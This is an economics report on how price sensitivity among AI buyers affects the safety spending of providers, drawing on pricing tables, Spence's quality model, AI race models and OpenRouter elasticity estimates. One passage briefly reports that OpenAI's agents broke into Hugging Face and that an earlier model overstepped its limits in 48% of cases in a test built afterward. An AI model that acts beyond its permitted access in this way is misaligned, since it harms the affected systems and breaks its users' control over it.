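# Price Sensitivity of AI Users and What It Means for Safety-Focused Providers

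## AI models as products: buyers, prices and kinds of safety

Price sensitivity is how much buyers change what they buy when a price changes. In the market for AI models, it can affect safety as well as profit. Some developers say they spend more on making their models safe than their customers or the law require, and they have to earn that money back from people who can often get the same work done with a cheaper model. They can keep spending this much if enough of those people pay extra for safety, or at least don't leave over the price. Otherwise, they have to cut the spending or find the money elsewhere.

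The products are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own as "agents". The best known are OpenAI's GPT models (used in ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, sell capable models for less.

### Tokens, APIs and weights

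Sellers measure model use in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, or three to four characters by the rule of thumb in Kimi's *Model Pricing*. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes) have separate prices, and output usually costs five times as much. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

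A customer's program sends requests to a model and receives its answers through an interface called an API, and the provider charges for every token. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with its model Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents: 20 cents for 50,000 input tokens, 30 cents for 15,000 output tokens and 8 cents for running time.

A closed model is available only through its maker or the maker's licensed partners. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produces), and any company can host the model and sell access to it. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists an outside host's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and half that for customers who can wait overnight. If a host charges much more than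 its costs, another host can offer the same model for less, whereas undercutting the seller of a closed model requires building a rival model.

### Four kinds of buyer

Price is most visible to developers who pay by the token, because they know what each request costs and can compare it to the cent with a competitor's rate.

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Kimi charges $19, $39, $99 or $199 a month, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have plans at $100, $200 and $500. Another question costs nothing extra within the plan's allowance, so subscribers run into usage limits instead. For example, Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) reports that the $100 and $200 ChatGPT plans included OpenAI's top model at no extra charge, with a cap on messages, while developers paid $50 per million output tokens for it. Whether subscribers pay extra for a top model can also depend on their plan. Claude Fast's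 *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), an unofficial guide, says that from July 2026 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan could spend up to half their weekly allowance on the company's top model, while those on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits for it at API rates.

Firms buy one seat per employee. The employee who picks the model usually sees no price, while the manager who signs the contract sees a total. Some large customers are also billed by usage. For example, OpenAI publishes rates per million tokens for chat under certain ChatGPT Enterprise agreements.

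Free users get smaller models and tighter limits, and sometimes give the provider data in exchange for access. Google, for example, improves its products using content submitted by free API customers but not by paying ones. A rival can't win free users by cutting prices, because they already pay nothing, but they can still switch to another free product that suits them better.

### What models cost in late 2026

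The table below gives standard list prices in US dollars per million tokens. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's price list and the Gemini prices from Google Cloud, both as of November 2026. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the prices of GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and November in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026). The dollar price for DeepSeek comes from Yotta Labs (2026) and is consistent with the price of 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The last column shows what the 65,000 tokens of Anthropic's coding session would cost at each price.

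| Model | Maker | Weights | Input | Output | Tokens for the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | 50¢ |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google | closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | 50¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | 25¢ |
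| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | 25¢ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open | $2.00 | $10.00 | 25¢ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | closed | $1.50 | $7.50 | 19¢ |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | DeepSeek | open | $0.15 | $0.60 | 1.7¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna (shorter prompts) | Anthropic, OpenAI | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1.3¢ |

The Carbon and Argon prices took effect on December 1, when a half-price promotion ended. DeepSeek doubles its price during peak hours.

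Anthropic's prices span this whole table, an 80-fold range, so a safety-focused provider can also sell cheap models. Open-weight models are not always the cheap option, but *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found them 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. The gap is smaller for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. In October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on its intelligence index and Opus at 58.

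Token prices are only a rough guide to what a job costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens to reach an answer. Willison reproduces Artificial Analysis's figures for the cost of running its full set of tests at maximum effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7,260, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $5,324, even though its price per token was five times Sonnet's. A buyer who compares only list prices can therefore mistakenly choose the model that costs more to use.

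### How fast capability gets cheaper

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens. In February 2025, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks, for 10 cents, a 300-fold drop in under two years. The drop is 600-fold from GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in 2020. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles these figures from price lists since 2020. A broader index in the same paper shows a slower decline, with the cost of equal quality falling 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or roughly sixfold a year. The rate evidently depends on which models are compared, but by all of these measures the price of a given level of capability soon falls to a fraction of what it was.

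Du credits nearly all of this to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper hardware. DeepSeek's latest model, for example, has 552 billion parameters, but DeepSeek (2026) reports that only 8 billion are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

Prices of the best models have not followed the same curve. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for models costing under 50 cents per million input tokens, and every 3.6 years for those above $5, though the fitted curve for the expensive group explains only 3% of the variation. Part of the difference comes from sorting models by price, since a model that gets cheap enough drops out of the expensive group. But it also matches how model makers have set prices, cutting them for old capabilities and charging a lot for new ones. A provider that needs wide margins to pay for safety work can find them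 at the frontier, but it has to stay there to keep them.

### Elasticity and willingness to pay

Economists measure the response to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If a provider cuts its price by 10% and customers buy 15% more tokens, the elasticity is 1.5 in size, and total spending rises by 3.5%. Below one, a price cut shrinks total spending. (The estimate of Demirer and colleagues for the short run is just above one.)

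Cross-price elasticity measures how demand for one product responds to a change in another product's price. If DeepSeek cuts its price by 10% and Claude loses 3% of its requests as a result, the cross-price elasticity is 0.3. This may matter more to a safety-focused company than own-price elasticity, because it measures how much demand the company loses when a rival cuts its price.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a product or one of its features. A translator who would pay up to $20 a month for a model that trains on her drafts, and up to $25 for the same model without the training, is willing to pay $5 for that privacy. List prices rarely isolate a single feature. One exception is the 10% surcharge that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge customers who want their data processed in a particular region. Customers who pay it value the feature at 10% or more of the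 base price, though many presumably do so to meet a legal duty.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

The benefits of safety can be private, going to the buyer, or external, going to other people. Buyers have a selfish reason to pay for private benefits, but no reason to pay for external ones apart from conscience and law.

Accuracy is mostly a private benefit, because the customer pays the penalty if the model gets a tax rule wrong. The same is true of privacy when the data is the customer's own. Honesty is a private benefit when a model tells its user that it could not finish a task. The benefit becomes external when a shop uses the model to serve its own customers, since the shop might earn more from a chatbot that oversells.

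The benefit of resistance to misuse is almost entirely external. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen protects strangers, while the paying customer gains nothing and may lose something. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes what customers give up. Safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Some of these questions come from people doing legitimate work, who can apply for looser settings. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which reduces a private benefit, the customer's privacy, to provide an external one. Anthropic is preparing a version of the monitoring that leaves the data on customers' own systems, and it lets eligible customers go without data retention until that version is ready.

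Some tests before release protect buyers, such as checks for made-up citations, while others protect everyone else, such as checks for help with weapons. Alignment research, the work of getting models to pursue the aims that people intend, can do both. Its largest promised benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, which rivals' customers enjoy as well, but it can also help keep an agent from overstepping its instructions and wrecking its user's files. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model its best aligned and offers this as a reason to delegate work with more confidence. In a test that OpenAI built after its own agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, an earlier model without safeguards overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, but the sales pitch is still good evidence that at least one large seller thinks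 customers will pay for some of what alignment research produces.

### Why buyers can't judge most of it

Du classifies tokens as experience goods, whose quality buyers learn by using them. This fits a model's coding ability, since buyers can see whether the program runs. But much of safety is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

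Suppose one model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10,000 requests, and a safer model does so in 1 of every 100,000. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure with the first model and a 99% chance with the second, so most users of either would report that nothing went wrong. A firm that sends ten million requests would see about 1,000 failures with the first and 100 with the second, if it can detect them. Private safety is therefore hardest for small buyers to judge from experience, while large buyers can partly overcome this problem by keeping records.

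Scale does not help buyers judge external safety. A customer who never tries to build a weapon learns nothing about whether the model would have helped, and nobody can tell from the absence of an attack alone whether the safeguards worked or no one tried. Customers also cannot tell from the model's answers whether the provider deleted a conversation as promised. They have to rely on the word of the seller or an outside tester.

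### What makes a provider safety-focused

In this report, a safety-focused provider is a company that names safety as one of its purposes and says it spends more on safety than customers or the law require. The stated purpose is public, so it is easy to verify. Checking the spending claim means relying on the company's own account and guessing what it would have spent if it cared only about profit. Visible restrictions are better evidence than statements because they reduce sales. Anthropic's rerouting and data retention, for example, annoy some of its best customers. But a company with no special interest in safety might adopt the same restrictions to avoid lawsuits and trouble with regulators.

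Anthropic is the main case because its safety claim is so central to the company. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, but it sells to the same buyers as other AI providers. OpenAI and Google also make safety claims, and the same doubts apply to theirs.

Anthropic has also charged a lot. Du scored sellers in March 2026 on measured quality per dollar, with the best-value model at 1. OpenAI scored 0.12 and Anthropic 0.04. This method favors tiny, nearly free models, because a mediocre answer at a tenth of a cent scores higher than an excellent one at ten cents, and Anthropic has since cut prices. But customers were clearly paying a premium for Claude, and it is hard to tell how much of it was for safety. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 mainly on capability. The benchmark table on its product page covers coding, science and office work but not safety, which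 the company addresses in a separate technical document.

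## How much safety a profit-seeking provider supplies

A provider that cares only about profit will still make its models safer up to a point, because some customers will pay more for a safer model, or leave if it isn't safe enough. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence worked out what level of quality a single seller will choose when it also sets the price. His model applies to safety if customers look for it in a product.

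### Spence's condition

The provider chooses a price p per million tokens and a level of safety s. Running the model costs c per million tokens. Safety adds k(s) to this, for example because a second model has to screen every answer. It also has a fixed cost F(s), such as researchers' salaries and tests before release, which stays the same however much customers use the model. Demand D(p, s) is the number of units, of a million tokens each, that the provider sells in a year. Yearly profit is

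profit = (p − c − k(s)) · D(p, s) − F(s)

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) splits costs the same way for capability. Training is a fixed cost, and every token has a production cost. A better model lets the seller charge more.

If the provider raises its price slightly, it earns more on each unit but loses the margin on customers who leave. At the best price these effects cancel out:

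D + (p − c − k) · Dₚ = 0

Here Dₚ is the change in demand when the price goes up by one step, a negative number. The best level of safety balances gains and losses too. One more step of safety changes demand by Dₛ, and each unit gained is worth the margin. But the step also adds k′ to the cost of every unit and F′ to the fixed cost:

(p − c − k) · Dₛ − k′ · D − F′ = 0

From the price equation, the margin p − c − k equals D/(−Dₚ). Substituting this into the safety equation and dividing by D gives

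w = k′(s) + F′(s)/D, where w = Dₛ/(−Dₚ)

Marginal customers are those who would leave after a small price rise, and w is the amount they will pay for one more step of safety. If that step adds 3 million units of demand and a one-cent price rise removes 1 million, w is 3 cents.

The same result follows without calculus. Suppose the provider adds a step of safety and raises its price by w. Marginal customers are exactly as well off as before, so sales don't change. On every unit, the provider collects w more and pays k′ more, and it also pays F′ once. It keeps adding safety until the gain no longer covers the cost.

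The elasticity of demand doesn't appear in this condition. Customers who leave quickly when the price rises by a cent also come quickly when the product improves by an amount they value at a cent, so price sensitivity alone is no reason to supply less safety. The condition also holds under competition if D is the demand left over at rivals' current prices and rivals don't react to the change.

Price sensitivity still matters because it affects volume and margins. When customers leave for cheaper rivals, D falls and each remaining unit has to cover more of the fixed cost. At the most profitable price, the margin as a share of the price is one divided by the elasticity, a standard formula that Ellison derives for MIT students in *Monopoly* (2022). With an elasticity of 4, the provider keeps 25 cents of each dollar after running costs, and with an elasticity of 10 it keeps 10 cents. This money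 has to cover training new models and any safety work that brings in no sales. As elasticity rises further, the margin approaches zero. Alex Smolin points out in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) that the efficient price of a token is the cost of processing it, and a provider that charged this would have nothing left for fixed costs.

### A safeguard that costs four cents

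If a provider sells one billion units a year, each a million tokens, a safeguard might cost it $20 million a year plus 2 cents a unit. The fixed cost adds another 2 cents a unit, bringing the total to 4 cents a unit, or $40 million a year. The safeguard pays for itself if marginal customers value it at 4 cents a unit or more.

If rivals take half the volume, the running cost stays at 2 cents a unit, but the fixed cost doubles to 4 cents because it is spread over half as many units. Marginal customers must then value the safeguard at 6 cents a unit for the provider to break even. If they value it at 5 cents, the safeguard would go from earning the provider $10 million a year to losing $5 million a year, even though customers care about safety as much as before.

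A safeguard that costs 4 cents per million input tokens takes up 1% of the $4 Anthropic charges for those tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, but 40% of the 10 cents it charges on Claude Haiku 5.5. A safeguard that buyers of an expensive model would hardly notice can therefore price a cheap model out of its market, unless the cheap model sells so many more tokens that the fixed cost per token falls to nearly zero. Even then, the running cost of 2 cents is 20% of Haiku's input price.

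### Marginal and average customers

The provider decides whether to add a safeguard based on what its marginal customers would pay for it, because the others stay either way. But the safeguard's total value depends on all customers. Suppose hobbyists buy 750 million of the provider's billion units and value the safeguard at 2 cents per unit, while hospitals and banks buy 250 million and value it at 18 cents. Together they value it at $60 million, more than the $40 million it costs. But if the marginal customers are all hobbyists, the provider can raise its price by only 2 cents without losing sales. The increase would bring in $20 million, which is $20 million less than the safeguard costs, so the provider leaves it out.

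The lecture notes *201 Notes* call this gap the Spence distortion. The distortion can also run in the opposite direction. If the marginal customers are cautious firms considering their first AI model, and the loyal ones are programmers who find safeguards a nuisance, the provider would supply more safety than its customers as a group want to pay for. According to Sibly (2008), both Spence and Eytan Sheshinski, who published a similar model in 1976, found that a monopolist's quality can be too high or too low. Ellison adds that a monopolist charges more and so sells to fewer people, often those who care most about quality, which partly offsets the distortion. The distortion disappears if all customers value quality equally. It also disappears in Hao and Merrill's model, where a better AI model raises what every buyer will pay by the same amount. That assumption may be roughly right for general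 capability, but it is less plausible for safety, because a hospital has far more to lose from a wrong answer than a hobbyist does.

Cheaper rivals can change who the marginal customers are. Smolin expects low-value users to move to cheap open-source models and high-value users to stay with premium ones, while the premium seller cuts prices for those in between. If the users in between care more about safety than those who left, w rises, which partly offsets the loss in volume.

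A provider can also sell the safeguard as an option. If hospitals and banks pay 18 cents a unit for it, the provider collects $45 million, spends $25 million and makes a $20 million profit. The 10% surcharge for processing data in a chosen region works this way. Optional pricing suits privacy and extra accuracy checks, but not protection against misuse, because a customer planning an attack would never select it.

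### Benefits to people who aren't customers

The best level of safety for society also counts people outside the sale. If a is what the average customer would pay for one more step of safety and e is what the step is worth to everyone else, both per unit sold, then for a given volume of sales the best level satisfies

a + e = k′(s) + F′(s)/D

The provider's condition has w on the left instead. It supplies too little safety whenever a + e is larger than w, and for safeguards against misuse, nearly all of the shortfall comes from e. Suppose every customer values the four-cent safeguard at 1 cent and it prevents 5 cents' worth of harm to strangers. The safeguard would bring the public $60 million a year in benefits and cost $40 million. But the provider can raise its price by only 1 cent, so it would lose $30 million a year by installing the safeguard. If it had to pay for the harm it causes,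 it would install it.

Some safeguards have a negative w. For example, Anthropic reroutes biology questions to weaker models, and w is negative for researchers who get worse answers as a result. If marginal customers would pay 1 cent a unit to avoid a safeguard that costs 4 cents a unit, the provider also has to cut its price by 1 cent to keep them, so the real cost is 5 cents a unit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same argument in general terms. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is sexual imagery generated without the consent of the victim, who is harmed but has no part in the sale of the AI service.

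The provider may not capture even the private benefits of safety in full. Spence's seller posts a price, but large customers negotiate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But they bargain over that fee, and if it is flat, a provider with half the bargaining power keeps only 50 cents of each dollar that its model is worth to a client. The provider may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each negotiates alone.

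Competition has mixed effects on safety in Tsoy's model. Client firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit, because each wants an edge over the others. More clients also make the provider's own investment more worthwhile, since one round of safety training serves them all. But with more rivals, each client earns less profit and so does less safety work. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the AI model gives client firms only a small cost advantage, which seems doubtful for today's best AI models. The results are most useful for everyday errors that hurt the firm deploying the AI model, where incentives for safety are better than they are for misuse.

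### Racing to be first

AI companies also compete on speed, which Spence's model leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's success.

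If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level s of μ/(en), or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/μ equals 1/n, so the team then has no reason to change its safety level. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own cuts to safety.

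The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2 (capability matters more than shortcuts) and e = 1 (each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more competitors and more information both usually make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak must take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. When capability matters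 little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Companies that fall behind may behave differently, because they also have to consider customers, lawyers and a board.

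Armstrong and colleagues make the strong assumptions that there is one finish line, one prize and one chance to choose, and that safety only slows a team down. In practice, AI companies release a new model every few months and sell it alongside their rivals' models, and some safety work helps sell it. Repeated choices matter a great deal in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the better model gets too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses out of self-interest to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

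In this model, more information about rivals also makes restraint easier to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one that stops holding back can build up a lead before its rival responds. In a single race, a firm that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners, but in a repeated race it can also check that the rival is holding back. The repeated race looks closer to the present industry, so I give more weight to its case for openness. That case depends on firms recognizing how large the danger is, and they may not.

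Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4%. If the labs kept racing but each raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance would still be 54%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan attributes most of the speed to the contest for commercial leadership, and less to each lab bearing only part of the danger. That result follows partly from the method, since Gan set the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed.

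In Gan's model, the labs' payoffs don't include customers' payments, so the labs face pressure to race even if no customer cares about price. In Spence's terms, a delay for testing is a fixed cost. If a month's delay lost the provider $100 million in profit, the fixed cost of the example safeguard would rise from $20 million to $120 million, and marginal customers would have to value it at 14 cents instead of 4. If the provider had no rivals, many customers would wait, and the delay would cost much less.

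### When markets reward responsible development

Plenty of industries have strong competition and fairly safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists the conditions that make this possible. Companies and customers both know how safe the products are, and customers pay less for unsafe ones or avoid them. A company that sells something dangerous loses its reputation, pays damages or faces new regulation, and it expects to be in business long enough for this to matter. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but according to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and the market already penalize them for unsafe products.

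They argue that AI meets these conditions poorly. Buyers can't inspect a neural network, and even its developers struggle to predict how it will fail. Many of the harms fall on third parties. Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. If progress comes in sudden leaps, a company may gain a huge advantage before customers or courts can respond.

A race to the bottom also requires a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues don't assume exists. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they do better than the leader. The fast fall in the price of AI capability suggests that copying is easy in AI too, though a leader that keeps improving its models can still charge high prices at the frontier.

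Where being first does matter, safety becomes a collective action problem: every company would prefer that all of them take care, but each gains by cutting corners. Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both take care and 4 each if neither does. If only one takes care, it earns 2 and the other earns 12. Each company then earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does. If fines and lost customers reduce the 12 to 8, taking care becomes the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make companies more likely to take care: more trust, larger gains from mutual care, smaller losses for a company that takes care alone, smaller gains from exploiting it, and larger losses when nobody takes care. Customers who pay for safety improve several of these at once, while those who switch to the cheapest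 provider increase the losses of a company that takes care alone.

### Owners who value safety for its own sake

Askell and colleagues treat companies as profit-seeking to study the worst case, and say they don't find it realistic. If a provider's owners value one more step of safety at v for each unit sold, the condition becomes

w + v = k′(s) + F′(s)/D

In the example where customers value the safeguard at 1 cent, owners who value it at 3 cents will install it and give up $30 million a year in profit.

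*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) shows that competition need not weaken such owners' ethical commitment, contrary to a common view. When customers are more price-sensitive, an ethical choice that raises costs loses a firm more customers, but margins are also thinner, so each lost customer reduces profit by less. If prices can adjust and the cost of acting ethically grows in proportion to sales, the two effects cancel exactly, for the same reason that elasticity drops out of Spence's condition.

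For AI, the weak assumption is that safety costs rise in proportion to volume. The cost of a filter that screens every answer roughly does, but research and testing costs are largely fixed. With fixed costs, a provider that loses volume has to value safety more to keep supplying it. This is less of a problem for owners who value research because the whole industry can use it, since that benefit doesn't shrink with their own sales. The result also requires flexible prices. Token prices change often, but monthly plans at $100 or $200 look more rigid. Dewatripont and Tirole find that with fixed prices, competition does erode ethics if customers dislike the ethical choice.

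Competition can also leave owners with too little profit to give up. A provider that would otherwise earn $100 million a year can afford the $30 million sacrifice. If competition cuts its profit to $20 million, it can't, unless investors cover the loss. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that highly ethical suppliers in this position end up copying less ethical ones, and that they may need protection from competition. Ponthière and Stevens (2024) go further in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, arguing that competition drives the most ethical suppliers out. Their argument seems more relevant to a company that spends heavily on safety nobody pays for, at least once its margins get thin.

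Caring about safety can even make a provider race harder. Askell and colleagues expect motives other than profit to almost always favor responsible development. But a lab that thinks its rivals are careless has more to gain from beating them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this acts like higher enmity, which leads to less safety. Such a lab also has little reason to slow down alone. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all.

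## How strongly demand responds to price

A provider that raises its prices to pay for safety work needs to know how much business it will lose. Researchers have only recently begun to estimate this, and their figures range from almost no response to a loss of nearly 2% of sales for each 1% increase in price. The figures vary this much partly because the researchers measured different things. A customer who finds a price too high can move to another host of the same model, switch to another model or use AI less, and only some of these choices reduce a given seller's sales.

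Most of the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Customers pay the posted price per token plus a small fee, and can change models by editing one line of code. Most are app developers, whom *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes as the most price-sensitive buyers in the market. The data don't include large firms with negotiated contracts, which probably respond less to price because they have already tested a model and built it into their systems.

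### Hosts of the same open-weight model

Hosts often charge different prices for the same open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of price from that of quality. They collected 32,539 daily observations of what each host on OpenRouter charged for a model and how many tokens it sold.

A simple comparison across all of these gives an elasticity of −0.55, which is negative because sales fall as prices rise. This probably understates how strongly demand responds to price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. Comparing only hosts of the same model gives −1.08. The preferred version also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity, and gives −1.11. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10% would sell about 12% more. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.7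 to −1.5, so it isn't clear whether the cut would raise or lower the host's revenue.

The whole market's elasticity must be smaller, because some of a host's new customers come from other hosts. Suppose two hosts sell 100 million tokens each. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 12 million tokens, 9 million of them from its competitor. Its own elasticity is about −1.2. But total sales rise by only 3 million tokens, or 1.5%, while the average price falls by about 5%, so the market's elasticity is about −0.3.

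Demand may respond more to price over several years, since firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of model quality fell by 71% a year. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about −2.9. The true figure must be much closer to zero, because models also became far more capable and OpenRouter became better known.

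The elasticity of −1.11 is a poor guide to demand for closed models. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude closed models because their prices hardly vary between sellers. A customer who leaves Claude also has to switch models, which should make demand for Claude less elastic than demand for a single host of an open model.

Given how similar the hosts' products are, though, −1.11 is a surprisingly weak response to price. Hosts do differ in speed and data handling, and daily figures miss customers who take weeks to react. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host for the customer and takes price into account. whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* treats the estimate as a general rule for providers, under which a price cut leaves revenue unchanged. The estimate supports this for a host of an open-weight model, but not for a company like Anthropic,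 which controls the only version of its product.

### Different models at different prices

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, compared price and usage across the models on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and the researchers concluded that demand is fairly insensitive to price.

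Price elasticity measures how demand changes when the price changes and the quality stays the same, so a flat trend between price and usage across models of unequal quality doesn't show it. Suppose an excellent model at $10 and a mediocre one at $1 each sell 100 million tokens. The trend is flat because the excellent model's quality makes up for its higher price, but that model might still lose half its customers if its price rose to $12.

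Zhang and colleagues deal with this by comparing models of the same measured capability, and they also adjust for speed, developer and how much text a model can take in at once. Their demand estimates cover 261 paid model versions, open and closed, from February 2024 to May 2026. The elasticity for the median version is about −0.7. A variant of the estimates that allows for closer competition among one developer's models gives an elasticity of up to about −1.2 for a model that makes up little of its developer's sales.

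Benchmarks don't measure everything customers pay for, such as reliability. If expensive models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, demand is more elastic than −0.7. The usual solution is to find a price change unrelated to quality. Zhang and colleagues tried using the January 2025 arrival of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which cost about a tenth as much as established models and might have forced the most expensive rivals to cut prices. But posted prices barely moved. The method also appeared to work equally well in all 26 eight-week periods they tested, so it was only detecting ordinary price differences between models.

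The few versions whose prices changed after launch give a coefficient of −0.36, with a margin of error that includes zero. The coefficient may be this small partly because developers whose software already works with a model only occasionally reconsider their choice, so a price change takes weeks to have its full effect. A launch price matters more because every customer sees it before adopting the model.

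Capability matters far more than price in these estimates. A model that is one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times its share of tokens. To match the stronger model's share, the weaker one would have to be about 53 times cheaper, or about 13 times cheaper at the upper end of the estimated price response. Zhang and colleagues also found that newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the token share that leading models lost in the year after launch, while price cuts on older models took almost none. For a safety-focused provider, delaying a release therefore looks commercially riskier than charging somewhat more.

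### Open rivals and closed rivals

A company that spends heavily on safety also needs to know what happens when a competitor cuts prices. In a student paper from New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimates this from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data ending in February 2026. The prices of individual models almost never change, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheap ones. A product's average price changes more often, though sometimes only because customers switch between the models in it.

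Lisk used a nested logit, a demand model that sorts products into groups and allows customers to switch more readily within a group than between groups. The groups here are open and closed AI models. The average cross-price elasticity within a group is 0.126, so if one product's price falls by 10%, another product in its group loses about 1.3% of its demand. Between groups, the average is 0.008, so the same price cut reduces demand for a product in the other group by about 0.08%. If ten products in one group all cut their prices by 10%, a product in the other group would lose about 0.8% of its demand.

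By these figures, a price cut by OpenAI would hurt Anthropic much more than one by DeepSeek. The gap between the groups remained when Lisk resampled the data. But the analysis uses only two groups, open and closed, so it treats a cheap closed model as a closer competitor to an expensive closed model than to a cheap open one. That seems doubtful for simple work.

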